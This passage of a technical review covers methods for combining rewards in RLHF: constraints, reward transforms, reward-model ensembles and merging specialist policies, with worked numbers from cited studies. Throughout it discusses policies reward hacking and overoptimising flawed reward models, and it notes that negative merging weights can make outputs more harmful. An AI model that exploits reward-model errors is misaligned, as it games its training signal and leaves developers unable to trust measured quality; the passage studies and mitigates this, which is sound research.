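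The Meta team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five tasks, including conversation, programming and safety. Each task had its own reward models, judges and training settings, according to Synced's *Scaling Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024). Xu and colleagues report that CGPO improved on standard RLHF by 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2, a test of general chat, and by 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a test of science and reasoning. CGPO also avoided the severe reward hacking that PPO showed on common programming benchmarks.

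These results come from a much larger model than those in most research on combining rewards. But CGPO changes several things at once, and separate settings for each task could account for part of the gain. Running several reward models and judges also takes more computing power, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The judges can make mistakes too, and a policy may learn to exploit them just as it exploits a reward model.

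### Stopping where a reward stops being reliable

The limit in Safe RLHF reflects a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) instead uses limits to deal with errors in the rewards. Training raises each reward only to what the paper calls its proxy point, the level where true quality peaks, as in Gao and colleagues' curves.

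The team tested the idea by having GPT-2 continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, the team used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity. They first maximised each reward alone to find the level at which this average peaked. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best combination of levels differed from the two individual peaks, so the team fitted a surface showing how the average varied with both rewards.

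The most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. Its multipliers can be negative, which lets training push an excessive reward back down. This version beat PPO with fixed weights, even though both methods had ten preliminary runs for tuning. It also stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. Thresholds 10% too high or too low gave worse results.

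This sensitivity is a drawback because finding the proxy points requires repeated measurements of true quality, which reward models are meant to avoid. A search procedure found good thresholds within a single training run, though Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of workable thresholds was small to begin with. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried the method with a learned reward model, estimated the proxy point several times and used the most conservative value.

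The multiplier and the policy each adjust to the other, so both can oscillate during training. Moskovitz and colleagues limited the multipliers' range and gave their updates little momentum, because otherwise a multiplier stayed high long after the policy had met its limit. The standard theory guarantees only that the averages of the policy and multiplier over training converge, not that the final policy, which a developer would deploy, does. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap for training in which each constrained objective has its own required minimum.

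### Aiming at the level of good examples

Good examples can supply the target levels without any measure of true quality. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy the highest reward when its response scores the same as an example response y* to the same prompt:

new reward = −(r(x, y) − r(x, y*))²

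With several rewards, the method applies this formula to each one, standardises the results and adds them. The examples then determine the trade-off, so nobody has to set a weight.

The team tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 7-billion-parameter policy and two rewards, one from a preference model and one for brevity.

| Summaries | Average preference reward | Average length in tokens |
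|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4.14 | 40 |
| Policy trained to imitate the examples | 0.03 | 44 |
| Policy aiming at the examples' preference reward only | 4.17 | 138 |
| Policy aiming at both of the examples' rewards | 4.23 | 39 |
| Policy trained on a tuned weighted sum | 4.68 | 50 |

Aiming for the examples' levels on both rewards matched them almost exactly. The weighted sum reached a higher preference reward with slightly longer summaries, but an AI judge rated the two policies' summaries as equally close to the examples overall. The main advantage of aiming for the examples' levels is therefore that it needs no search over weights.

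However, the method needs an example for every training prompt. The examples also limit how high the policy is trained to score, because a response two points above the target is penalized as much as one two points below it. This keeps the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, but it also discourages real improvements on the examples. Rita and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also reproduce biases in the examples.

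### Good on every objective

A developer can also reshape the scores before adding them, so that further gains on a good score count for less. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response "good" on an objective if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. If the judgements on different objectives are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

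total = log σ(r₁ − r₁_ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂_ref) + …

Suppose one response scores 4 and −2 relative to the references, and another scores 1 and 1. Both plain sums are 2. The transformed totals are

log σ(4) + log σ(−2) = −0.02 − 2.13 = −2.15

log σ(1) + log σ(1) = −0.31 − 0.31 = −0.63

up to rounding. The uneven response has a 12% chance of being good on both objectives, and the balanced response has a 53% chance. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the balanced response against the uneven one by about 4.6, whereas the plain sum would leave them unchanged. For the uneven response, a small improvement in the score of −2 now adds about 49 times as much as the same improvement in the score of 4.

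The same flattening discourages reward hacking on a single objective. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. A reward model can hardly distinguish these responses, but the raw reward multiplies the odds of the better one by about 10, while the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01.

Lowering an objective's reference makes that objective easier to satisfy and shifts effort to the others, so references act like the weights in a plain sum. For harmlessness alone, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" as references. For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the score that 15% of the starting model's responses to a prompt would exceed. The reference has to depend on the prompt, because a Bradley-Terry score can shift by any amount from one prompt to another. With a constant reference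 of zero, the transform did worse than the raw reward.

The experiments used a small PaLM 2 model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. At every KL distance from the starting model, the transformed sum produced more responses that beat that model's median on both objectives. It also helped in two settings with little reward hacking, best-of-n sampling and training that stayed close to the starting model, so part of the gain came from balancing the two objectives better. In the single-objective tests, the transform reduced two known forms of reward hacking, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

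The success measure in the two-objective test favours the method, because it counts the same kind of response that the transformed sum rewards. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. The independence assumption can also fail. If the people who are strict about helpfulness are also strict about harmlessness, the balanced response's chance of passing both tests could be as high as 73%.

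### A steeper penalty for low scores

Below its reference, the log-sigmoid transform is nearly a straight line with a slope of 1, so it penalises a very low score no more steeply than the raw reward does. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow from the Inada conditions in economics. Under these conditions, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and the first units are worth an enormous amount. Their transform uses a threshold τ, a penalty factor b and a parameter γ that controls how quickly gains flatten out. With γ = 1 it is

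log(r − τ + 1) above the threshold

b · (r − τ) at or below it

The transform follows the Inada conditions only loosely because its slope below the threshold is fixed at b. With b = 2 and τ = 0, the scores 4 and −2 become 1.61 and −4, for a total of −2.39. The scores 1 and 1 become 0.69 each, for a total of 1.39.

The team transformed only the harmlessness reward and trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model. A larger Gemma model compared the trained model's responses with those of a policy trained on the plain sum of the rewards. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformed reward won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, though 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

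Further runs varied one part of the transform at a time. Without the flattening above the threshold, the win rates were 65% and 60%, about as good on average as with the full transform. Without the steeper penalty, the win rate on helpfulness fell to 7% because the model kept dodging questions. It is odd that a weaker penalty for harm made the model more evasive, and the result suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose those settings by grid search and say that finding better ways to choose the threshold is a priority. Their baseline also used equal weights throughout, so a better-tuned sum might have achieved some of the improvement.

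### Raising the lowest score

Taking the minimum goes furthest in protecting the weakest score, because no other score can make up for it. The soft minimum is a smoother version:

soft minimum = −T · log[exp(−r₁/T) + exp(−r₂/T) + …]

As T approaches zero, the rule becomes the ordinary minimum. As T grows, the rewards' influence becomes more equal, as in a sum with equal weights. At T = 1, the lower score in the pair (4, −2) has 99.8% of the influence. Some ensembles also take a minimum, but they take it over several models of one objective to guard against error.

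*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the minimum to groups of people. It sorts the comparisons into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each, and trains the policy to maximise

the lowest of the groups' average rewards − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Suppose 90% of users score one style of answer 8 and another 6, while the other 10% score them 2 and 5. The first style averages 7.4 and the second 5.9, so ordinary training favours the first. The maximin rule selects the second, because its lowest group score is 5, compared with 2 for the first. Choosing between these rules requires a judgment about how much influence a minority should have.

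Comparing groups this way requires their scores to share a zero. Otherwise, one reward model's scores may be so high that they are never the minimum. Errors also matter more. The table compares the rules on the two earlier responses and on two responses to a prompt where one reward model gives −3 to any response. This could happen if a harmlessness model scores every mention of a drug as dangerous.

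| Rule | (4, −2) | (1, 1) | (1, −3) | (3, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid total | −2.15 | −0.63 | −3.36 | −3.10 |
| Inada-style total, b = 2 | −2.39 | 1.39 | −5.31 | −4.61 |
| Soft minimum, T = 1 | −2.00 | 0.31 | −3.02 | −3.00 |
| Minimum | −2 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

All four non-linear rules prefer the balanced response (1, 1) to (4, −2). With the stuck reward, the minimum does not reward the policy for raising its other score from 1 to 3, and the soft minimum barely does. The log-sigmoid and Inada-style totals still reward the improvement, because they transform each score separately and the stuck score adds the same amount to both responses' totals. A randomly fluctuating reward does more damage under the minimum, because it determines the total whenever it is lowest.

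## Ensembles: several reward models for one objective

An ensemble combines several scores for the same objective to guard against errors in any one of them, whereas limits and non-linear rules are mostly used to set trade-offs between objectives.

### Why disagreement is useful

Reward models that are about equally accurate on familiar data can still disagree about unfamiliar responses, as Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 models did. This happens because each model's score on an unfamiliar response depends partly on accidents of training, such as the order of the examples. If the models err in different ways, a response that exploits one model's error gets a high score from that model and ordinary scores from the rest. Training can then discount the high score without new human labels.

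The KL penalty cannot make this distinction, because it penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model whether the new responses are better or merely exploit the reward model. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, point to a further weakness. The penalty for a sampled response is β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], which is zero or negative if the policy gives the response no more probability than the starting model did. A poor response that the reward model overrates can therefore go unpenalized when training samples it. A penalty for disagreement among the reward models would still apply, and it would let the policy move far from its starting point as long as they agreed that the responses were good.

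An ensemble helps only if its members make different errors. If every member overrates long answers, the members agree and the ensemble doesn't detect the error. Eisenstein and colleagues found this to be a real limitation.

### Four ways to combine the scores

The mean adds the k scores and divides by k. The median is the middle score, and the minimum is the lowest. The fourth rule subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean:

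combined score = mean − λ · variance

The table applies these rules, with λ = 0.5, to three replies that five reward models have scored.

| Rule | Reply A: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Reply B: 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | Reply C: 8, 8, 8, 8, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Median | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean − 0.5 · variance | 2 | −1.52 | 2.68 |

Reply B looks like reward hacking, since one model gives it an 8 and four give it a 1. The mean still ranks it above reply A, while the other three rules prefer A. Reply C has one unusually low score, which is enough for the minimum to rank it below A. The variance rule subtracts nearly four points from C, exactly as many as from B. The median handles both replies well, but it fails if three or more of the five models share an error.

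Some researchers subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance, because the standard deviation is in the same units as the scores. Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a variance multiplier λ that works for one set of reward models may not suit another whose scores are on a different scale.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive three of the rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may replace the ensemble's spread of scores with a more pessimistic one, but pays β times the KL distance between the two. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

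combined score = −β · log[average of exp(−rᵢ/β)]

This is the earlier soft minimum with the sum replaced by an average. It approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

With β = 1 the variance weight is 0.5, as in the table, but the full formula gives reply B a score of 1.22, while the variance rule gives −1.52. That is below the lowest score from any of the five models, which no reweighting of those scores could produce. The variance rule fails here because one score lies far from the others, which is the pattern an ensemble is supposed to catch. It still ranks A and B correctly, but it could reject a good reply because of one stray score.

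Five models also give only a rough estimate of the variance. With k models, the typical error is √(2/(k − 1)), or about 71% for k = 5. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because estimates of the finer features of the distribution would be even worse. They also suggest setting λ = 1/(2β), where β is the KL penalty coefficient, so that λ needs no tuning. With β = 0.01, λ is 50, whereas Coste and colleagues had good results with λ = 0.5. The theory allows the two coefficients to differ, and Hahami and colleagues report no training experiments, so their default is hard to recommend yet.

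### Scores need a shared zero

Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, which can differ between two reward models for the same prompt. This causes problems for three of the four rules.

Suppose model 1 scores two responses 4 and 1, and model 2 scores them 2 and 3. The minimum is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second, so the first wins. Adding ten points to both of model 1's scores leaves all its predictions unchanged, but its scores become 14 and 11. Both minimums now come from model 2, and the second response wins by 3 to 2. The variances also change, from 1 for each response to 36 and 16. Only the gap between the two mean scores stays the same.

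Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small term to the reward model's training loss:

η · (r(x, y₊) + r(x, y₋))²

The term pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, so every model centres its scores around zero. A small η is enough because the comparisons do not constrain the constant. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", already have a fixed zero and need no correction.

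### The first systematic test

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in Gao and colleagues' design, in which a gold reward model takes the place of people. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy from Pythia, an open family of language models, wrote pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the better response in each pair. The team trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on these labels, both unchanged and with 25% flipped. The five members of each ensemble had the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples.

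Best-of-n sampling went up to n = 12,500. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the mean overoptimised with noisy labels.

A percentage gain in a reward score depends on where the score's zero lies, so win rates better show the size of the effect. On noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single model's choice about 58% of the time, and the three rules differed by only half a percentage point. Ensembles still helped with larger reward models, at least in this experiment. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance rule.

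Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in PPO than in best-of-n sampling. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score, even when the team extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. The choice of rule also mattered more in PPO. With the largest reward models and noisy labels, policies trained on the mean beat those trained on a single model 56% of the time, and policies trained with the variance rule did so 63% of the time.

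Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed, which is the most direct evidence for the mechanism. During PPO on noisy labels, the variance among the five members grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised their mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule. So a policy that maximises the mean drifts towards responses on which the members disagree, and the variance penalty largely prevents this.

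The method needed little tuning. Four members did noticeably better than three, a fifth added little, and most reasonable values of λ worked.

The sample answers show what the policies gained and what they did not. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy with a single reward model named the right one and then repeated, sentence after sentence, that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance rule was more varied and less repetitive, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. (It is about 14 miles south.)

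In Coste and colleagues' experiments, all the labels came from one gold model on one set of prompts, and the simulated noise was random. Human mistakes are often systematic, for instance when tired annotators favour longer answers, and such mistakes are more likely to affect all five ensemble members alike. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, found only small differences between the rules for combining the members' scores. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was the worst overall. The case for a cautious rule therefore depends heavily on Coste and colleagues' setting, where the noise was high and the reward models were small.

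### What an ensemble costs

Training five reward models takes about five times as long as training one, although the runs can go in parallel. Coste and colleagues consider this little compute compared with pretraining a larger model, since each member starts from the same pretrained model. Scoring is the bigger burden, because PPO has to score every response it samples. Using 1.1-billion-parameter models, Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, measured about four hours of training for an ensemble of four and one hour for a single reward model. Scoring a batch took 1,544 milliseconds with the ensemble and 382 with the single model.

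An ensemble can need too much memory to run. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, could not run PPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models because all three had to be loaded into memory alongside the policy. They compare designs by number of parameters. In the table, M is the size of the main network, L the size of a final layer that turns the network's output into a score, and A the size of an adapter, a small trainable addition to the network.

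| Design | Parameters for k members | Passes through the main network per response |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + L) | k |
| Shared network, separate adapters and final layers | M + kL + kA | k |
| Shared network, separate final layers | M + kL | 1 |
| One model with averaged parameters | M + L | 1 |

Adapters save memory but not much computation. Each one changes the network's internal calculations, so scoring a response still takes one pass through the network for every ensemble member.

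### Adapters and shared networks

The usual adapter comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to it. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it holds about 65,500, or 0.4% as many.

Adapters that start from different random values can end up very similar, because each makes only a small change to the same network. Zhai and colleagues found that disagreement among ordinary adapters was a poor guide to overoptimisation. It rose steeply early in training and then differed little between good responses and those of an overoptimised policy.

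To fix this, they train the adapters to differ. They stack the A matrices of all five adapters into one tall matrix. Its rank, the number of independent directions it contains, is the same as a single adapter's if the adapters are identical, and can be up to five times as high if they are all different. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so the training encourages a high nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, as a smooth substitute. PPO then receives the average score minus a multiple of the standard deviation, measured relative to its average so far.

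On a helpfulness dataset with Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 68.5% for one fully trained reward model, 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 72.0% for diverse adapters. On summaries, with a much smaller model, both kinds of adapter scored 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for the fully trained model. The five adapters together amount to only 1.25% of the larger model's parameters, so an ensemble of five needs about 7.1 billion parameters, compared with 35 billion for five full models.

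In the summarisation task, a policy trained to maximise the average reward from the diverse adapters still clearly overoptimised. Penalising disagreement between the adapters removed the overoptimisation and raised the gold score, while the proxy score fell. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can also discourage good responses that are merely unusual, and that calculating the nuclear norm adds training time.

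Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone trained poorly because the underlying network had never learned to predict rewards, so they first trained the whole network on part of the preference data and then added three adapters. The resulting ensemble matched three separate models in best-of-n sampling and gave the best results in PPO. On MT-Bench, a test of conversations with follow-up questions, it scored 4.35 and separate final layers scored 4.20, each with an error margin of about 0.1, so the difference could be due to chance. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean did no better than using the mean alone.

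Separate final layers on one shared network take even less compute. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three final layers and used the lowest of the three scores. PPO with this model reached about the same score from a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model as PPO with three separate reward models. The shared model also needed only one pass through the preference data, while the team trained each separate model for three.

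It is a little surprising that this works, because all three final layers receive the same description of a response and can disagree only about how to weigh its features. If the shared network misses an error, no final layer can detect it. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence from summarisation that disagreement between such layers is only weakly related to actual error, and suggest that the more open-ended prompts in their data explain the better result. They averaged over three seeds but used only one dataset, so this explanation remains a guess.

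### Averaging the parameters

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, go further and turn the ensemble into a single model. They train several reward models from the same pretrained network and average them parameter by parameter:

φ = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₖ)/k

Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense, because the same parameter can play a different role in each. Networks that share their pretraining stay close enough together for the average to work. In Ramé and colleagues' tests, the averaged model was at least as accurate as the average of its members' accuracies. The members still have to differ, so the team varied the order of the data, the learning rate, the dropout rate and the checkpoint from which each run began. (Merging applies the same operation to policies.)

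When ensemble members differ only slightly, averaging their parameters gives nearly the same scores as averaging their predictions. The scores differ more on features that only some members have learned. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer network, in which the first layer detects features and the second converts them into a score. Suppose one of five members has memorised a mislabelled example by relying on an odd phrase in it. In that member, the first layer detects the phrase with strength 1, and the second layer gives that feature a weight of 1. In the other four, both values are 0.

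- Averaging the predictions gives the phrase an influence of (1 × 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.2.
- Averaging the parameters gives a detector of strength 0.2 and a weight of 0.2, so the influence is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

In general, a feature learned in a fraction p of the runs keeps an influence of p when the models' predictions are averaged and p² when their parameters are averaged. A feature learned in every run keeps its full influence with either method. Memorised errors tend to vary from run to run, while real signs of quality recur, so averaging the parameters weakens the errors more than the signs of quality.

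To test this, the team swapped 25% of the training labels. The averaged model reproduced the swapped labels much less often than an ensemble that averaged predictions. It was slightly less accurate on correctly labelled training examples and more accurate, by at most about a percentage point, on summaries from new policies.

The effect on policies was larger. On summaries of Reddit posts, a policy trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The large language model that had labelled the training data also judged these comparisons, so the figure measures how well the policy met that model's preferences rather than people's. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking but did not raise peak performance, perhaps because the additional four were less accurate. Because of the cost, Ramé and colleagues compared their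 method only with a conventional ensemble of two. Averaging the two models' parameters worked better than averaging their predictions, but they did not test whether this holds for six.

WARM produces a single model with one score, so it loses the disagreement between members, and the minimum, median and variance rules can't be used. If the mean is about as good as these cautious rules, this loss matters little. All the members must also share an architecture and pretraining, whereas a conventional ensemble can combine unrelated models. Nor does WARM remove an error that every run learns. Ramé and colleagues give the example of reward models that all rely on the length of a summary, in which case p = 1 and the averaged model relies on length just as much.

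### Training experts and merging them

Fu and Xue's UMM-RM gets its variety from inside one network. It copies certain layers of the starting model eight times. One copy, the shared expert, processes every token with a fixed weight of 0.75. A small router selects which of the other seven also contribute to each token. After training on preference data, the method averages the eight copies back into one. The shared expert keeps its weight, and the other seven split the remaining 0.25 in proportions learned from 1,000 comparisons. Training takes about two hours, twice as long as an ordinary reward model and half as long as an ensemble of four. Scoring is as fast as with a single model.

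Fu and Xue trained policies against the different reward models and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the policies' responses. The table gives the results for the two larger versions, in which the router chose four or six experts per token.

| UMM-RM against | Four experts: wins / losses | Six experts: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 30.6% / 23.9% | 36.4% / 21.3% |
| Ensemble, mean | 11.8% / 17.1% | 22.0% / 17.6% |
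| Ensemble, minimum | 27.0% / 9.6% | 28.3% / 11.5% |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 16.5% / 9.6% | 23.9% / 13.7% |

The rest were ties, which made up at least 60% of every comparison with an ensemble. Against the plain mean, one version of UMM-RM lost and the other narrowly won, so its main advantage over that ensemble is speed. The mean was the strongest of the three ensemble rules in this test, contrary to what Coste and colleagues found.

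The merged model did not end reward hacking. Its gold score peaked and then declined during PPO, although it stayed well above a single reward model's. The result also depended on the shared expert's weight. At 0.1, the proxy score kept rising late in training while the gold score fell.

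## Merging: one specialist for each reward

Merging trains a separate policy, or specialist, for each reward. After training, users can combine the specialists in whatever proportions they like.

In *Rewarded soups*, Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argue that fixing the weights in advance leaves engineers to guess what users will want. Covering the possibilities with fixed-weight training takes a separate run for each weight vector. If the weights move in steps of 0.1, that means 11 runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Merging takes one run per objective and can also produce models for weight vectors between the steps.

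Teams can also train specialists separately. The supplement to *Rewarded soups* points out that the training runs need no communication between servers, so each team can keep its data private. Adding an objective requires training one new specialist, without retraining the old ones.

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied merging to personal preferences. They trained six specialists, one for each preference in three opposing pairs, such as answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student. Merging one specialist from each pair covers all eight combinations. With ten pairs, 20 specialists would cover 1,024 combinations. On 50 prompts, crowdworkers preferred the merged 7-billion-parameter models to one trained with ordinary RLHF in 55% of the comparisons that were not ties.

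### Averaging the parameters

Rewarded Soups, the method of Ramé and colleagues, combines k specialists parameter by parameter:

θ = w₁ · θ₁ + w₂ · θ₂ + … + wₖ · θₖ

Here θᵢ stands for all the parameters of specialist i. The merged model is the same size as a single specialist, so it takes no more compute to run. The simplest version uses the user's weight vector as the merging weights. A developer can also try several sets of merging weights and keep the set that scores best on held-out prompts.

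*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that parameter averaging has no general guarantee of working. Its example uses a language model's attention layers, which depend on the product of two matrices, Q and K. Flipping the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. But averaging the flipped model with the original turns both matrices into zeros, which breaks the layer.

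As with the reward models in WARM, a shared pretrained starting point normally keeps the specialists close enough to average. Between two nearby specialists, the model's predictions f are roughly a linear function of the parameters. With θ as the merged parameters,

f(θ₁) ≈ f(θ) + slope · (θ₁ − θ)

f(θ₂) ≈ f(θ) + slope · (θ₂ − θ)

The slope terms cancel in the weighted average of these two lines because θ is the same weighted average of θ₁ and θ₂. That leaves f(θ), so averaging the specialists' parameters gives nearly the same result as averaging their predictions. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance between the specialists.

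Ramé and colleagues rely on the working hypothesis that, on every reward, the merged policy scores at least the weighted average of the specialists' scores. If two specialists score 9 and 2 for helpfulness, an equal-weight merge should score at least 5.5. No theory guarantees this for real networks, so the support for it comes from experiments.

The team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with PPO and small adapters on summaries, technical questions, film reviews and assistant replies, using two reward models for each task. The merged policies scored above the straight line between the two specialists, and their curve passed through the point reached by a policy trained on the average of the two rewards. For summaries, the team also trained a series of fixed-weight policies and measured the area that each front failed to cover (lower is better). Merging needed only two training runs and roughly matched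 the series, scoring 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

Merging also worked well outside text. In image captioning, the two fronts covered the same area, and in image generation, the merged front was better. For a simulated humanoid learning to walk, training on the average of the rewards did slightly better than merging.

On the language tasks, Ramé and colleagues scored the policies with the same reward models used to train them, so the scores would not reveal whether a specialist had exploited an error in its reward model. The experiments show that merging preserves what the specialists learned, which may include such exploits.

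In the captioning experiment, averaging the specialists' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, though it doubled the cost of running the model.

### Mixing the predictions

Multi-Objective Decoding, from Shi and colleagues, keeps the specialists separate and combines their predictions while they write. Its rule follows from the exact solution for a policy with a KL penalty, which for an optimal specialist is πᵢ = π₀ · exp(rᵢ/β) / Zᵢ. Raise each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results. The weights sum to one, so the powers of π₀ combine into a single π₀, and the rewards add up in the exponent:

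π₁^w₁ · … · πₖ^wₖ = π₀ · exp((w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ)/β) / (Z₁^w₁ · … · Zₖ^wₖ)

The denominator is the same for every response to a prompt, and the rest of the expression is the exact solution for the weighted sum of the rewards. The best policy for a weighted reward is therefore proportional to the weighted product of the specialists' probabilities, provided that all the specialists share a starting model and a value of β. Combining them this way requires no further training and no access to the reward models.

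The tax example confirms this. With β = 1, the helpfulness specialist favours evasion over deductions by exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. The harmlessness specialist favours deductions over evasion by exp(7), or about 1,100 to 1. The equal-weight mixture takes the square root of each ratio, so it favours deductions by √(1,100/7.4), or about 12 to 1. A policy trained on the equal-weight total has the same odds.

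A language model cannot compute this product for every possible response, so Multi-Objective Decoding applies it to one token at a time. For each candidate token, it multiplies each specialist's log-probability by that specialist's weight and adds the results, then picks the token with the highest sum.

Shi and colleagues trained specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With equal weights, mixing the specialists' predictions earned 12.8% more reward than averaging their parameters, though this percentage depends on the rewards' zero points. Policies trained directly on the weighted total of the rewards still did better at balancing harmlessness and humour.

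Averaging parameters requires specialists with the same architecture, but mixing predictions requires only that they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter programming model with two 13-billion-parameter models for safety and general quality. With 75% of the weight on the programming model, the mixture solved 45.1% of a set of programming problems, compared with 41.7% for the programming model alone. With equal weights, it solved 22.0%, fewer than any of the three models alone. These results suggest that the weights need testing. The derivation does not strictly cover this case because the models had different starting points.

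The weights can be negative. Weights of 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −12.0, and weights of 5 and −4 lowered it to −14.9. Parameter averaging with weights of 5 and −4 produced only a repeated word. Shi and colleagues present this as evidence of fine control, but it also means that anyone who can set the weights freely can use a safety specialist to make responses more harmful.

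### Where the formula stops being exact

Real specialists are only approximately optimal, and Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Suppose each specialist's log-probability for every response is within L of the optimal value, and the starting model's KL divergence from each specialist, actual or optimal, is at most C. Then the whole-response mixture falls short of the optimum by at most 2 · exp(C) · L. With C = 1 and L = 0.1, the bound is about 0.54. The condition on L is hard to meet because it covers even responses that training almost never samples.

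Combining the specialists token by token introduces a different error. Suppose a response can open with A or B, and both specialists give the two openings equal probability. After A, only two continuations are possible, and each specialist gives 99% to a different one. After B, both give 100% to the same continuation. The exact product, taken over whole responses with equal weights, opens with B 83% of the time because the specialists' probabilities match after B and conflict after A. The token-by-token rule uses only the next-token probabilities, so it gives A and B equal probability. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation may lower performance.

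Every specialist also has to run at every step. In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) timed a similar method that mixes the predictions of two models, and found that it took nearly twice as long as running one. As with ensembles, adapters reduce memory use but not the number of passes through the network. Rewarded Soups merges the specialists once, before any text is generated.

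### A compromise that neither specialist produces

Wang and colleagues also describe a case in which mixing fails completely. A prompt has three possible outputs, which two rewards score as follows.

| Output | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The third output is best whenever both weights are above 0.25. But without a KL penalty, the specialist for reward 1 always produces the first output and the specialist for reward 2 always produces the second, so no mixture of their predictions can produce the third. Rewarded Soups also failed on this example when Wang and colleagues tried it, while a model trained on many weight vectors produced the third output. In the tax example, mixing could likewise fail to produce the deductions reply if the helpfulness specialist suggested only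 evasion and the harmlessness specialist suggested only emigration.

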